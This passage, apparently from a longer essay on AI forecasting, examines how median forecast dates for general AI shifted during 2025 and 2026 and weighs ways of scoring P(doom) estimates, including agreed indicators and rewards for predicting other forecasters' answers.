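From August 2025 to July 2026, the median forecast date for "weakly general AI" moved 16 months later. It would have moved 11 months later if forecasters had given the event the same chance of happening every month. The median for the "first general AI system" moved 11 months later between August and November 2025, rather than the three months expected on the same assumption. Over the next eight months, it moved eight months earlier instead of eight months later.

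These swings look much smaller when expressed as probabilities. The table uses the median date forecast in August 2025 as a deadline and assumes that, at each reading, forecasters gave the event an equal chance in every future month.

| Probability of arrival by the deadline | Aug 2025 | Nov 2025 | Jul 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "weakly general AI" by April 2027 | 50% | 39% | 22% |
| the same, if the monthly chance had stayed constant | 50% | 45% | 27% |
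| "first general AI system" by July 2032 | 50% | 46% | 49% |
| the same, if the monthly chance had stayed constant | 50% | 49% | 45% |

Apart from the effect of passing time, no forecast in the table moved by more than about six points. For "weakly general AI", the implied chance of arrival in any given month fell from 3.4% to 2.7%. Apparently, either forecasters had become a little less confident or new forecasters who expected later dates had joined.

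Both medians quickly moved to later dates in the autumn of 2025, after GPT-5 had disappointed people, and then moved earlier again. This reversal is weak evidence that forecasters had overreacted, because three readings contain only two changes, and if the direction of each change were random, the second would reverse the first half of the time. The readings are also months apart, so they miss any swings in between. A proper test for excess movement would need daily probabilities instead of median dates.

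The earlier revisions look more suspicious. According to Alexander, the median for the easier question started at 2055, dropped by about 20 years after GPT-3 came out in 2020, and then rose by about 15 for no obvious reason. It fell sharply again around April 2022, when Google published its PaLM model, though some forecasters said at the time that PaLM had merely confirmed a trend they already knew about. ChatGPT and GPT-4 then hardly moved the median.

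Kokotajlo offered an explanation in which nobody overreacted to a model. He thought exciting news gets people to reconsider and argue about their timelines, so revisions that come from better thinking cluster around big announcements. He hadn't revisited his own forecast on the question for about two years, until around the time of these releases.

### Can anything stand in for a score on P(doom)?

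We could score a P(doom) estimate only if humanity survived, and survival is very weak evidence about who was right. Suppose one person gives extinction a 10% chance within a decade and another gives it 0.1%. If humanity is still here after ten years, someone who initially trusted both equally should favour the second by only 53% to 47%, because both considered survival likely.

Forecasts of smaller harms, such as those in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, can be scored instead. Seismologists can estimate the frequency of great earthquakes from that of small ones because the two follow a known pattern, but nobody has found such a pattern for AI. If early accidents lead to better protection, someone who correctly predicts many small disasters could also be wrong to expect a large one.

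Forecasters can also agree on indicators in advance, as the survey for 2025 tried to do with OpenAI's risk ratings. But OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, so that question never resolved, and it changed the weapons category halfway through the year. Because a company can change or drop its own indicators, an outside group should define and measure them. Even a well-designed indicator may have little to do with extinction. The best ones from the collaboration between sceptics and worriers would have narrowed their disagreement by only about one point in 20.

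The last option is to reward people for predicting other people's forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute already uses its panel's opinion to settle its question about AGI. For P(doom), the organisers could ask each participant to guess the median answer of a separate group of careful forecasters, and pay those who come closest. They could do this straight away, and it would give participants a reason to look for arguments that other careful people will find convincing.

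The drawback is that it rewards people for conforming. A participant who believes the risk is 10%, but expects the other group to say 3%, earns more by answering 3%. The two groups could predict each other perfectly and both be wrong by a factor of 100. Such answers are also easy to misreport. After the Forecasting Research Institute published *Introducing LEAP*, a reader found an error in how it had presented a question that asked panellists to predict one another's views, and the institute revised its report.

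All three methods can help to identify people who are careless or overconfident. None can show whether the right number is 10% or 0.1%.

### Overdue learning or overreaction?

Between 2022 and 2026, published AGI dates mostly moved earlier, and extinction went from a specialist concern to a subject of opinion polls. The forecasting record justifies a good part of the shift in AGI dates. The researchers surveyed in 2022 predicted dates that were too late for all nine milestones that Alexander could grade, and the experts and superforecasters in that year's tournament underestimated language models. Forecasters who are wrong in the same direction that often should revise their forecasts. If anything, many of them revised too slowly, since the researchers' median date for AGI moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey and then earlier again in the next one.

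Overreaction should instead produce reversals, and there have been some. Forecasts on Metaculus's easier question moved earlier after GPT-3 and then most of the way back, forecasts for FrontierMath overshot after o3, and the AI Futures Project moved its forecast from 2027 to later dates and back within two years. But the largest of these reversals happened before 2022. The median on Metaculus's harder question moved from 2040 to 2032 between October 2022 and August 2025 and was still 2032 a year later. Excitement about a particular model can't easily explain a shift that lasted that long.

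The direction of the change is easier to defend than its size. These successes and failures all concern AI's performance on tests or companies' sales, and a forecaster who underestimated those may still have been right that AGI is decades away. Open Philanthropy's review found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark results and overestimated several other measures, while forecasts for 2025 were right about most benchmarks and far too low on revenue. No simple rule for correcting AI forecasts would have worked in both periods.

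Less evidence supports the change in how people talk about extinction. Faster progress than expected is a reason to raise P(doom) somewhat, but the forecasting record doesn't show by how much. Ordinary Americans, at least, hadn't panicked by the end of 2025. About 0.6% of them named technology as the country's most important problem, compared with the 2% that the forecasters in the 2025 survey had expected. That was nine months before Coxon's resignation, and nobody has yet published a comparable figure for the months after it.

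Alexander warns against using a poor forecasting record as an excuse to move a forecast in the direction one already prefers. Sceptics who want a later date can cite only SWE-bench and the 65% grade for *AI 2027*, while worriers who want an earlier one can cite only revenue and the 2022 milestones.
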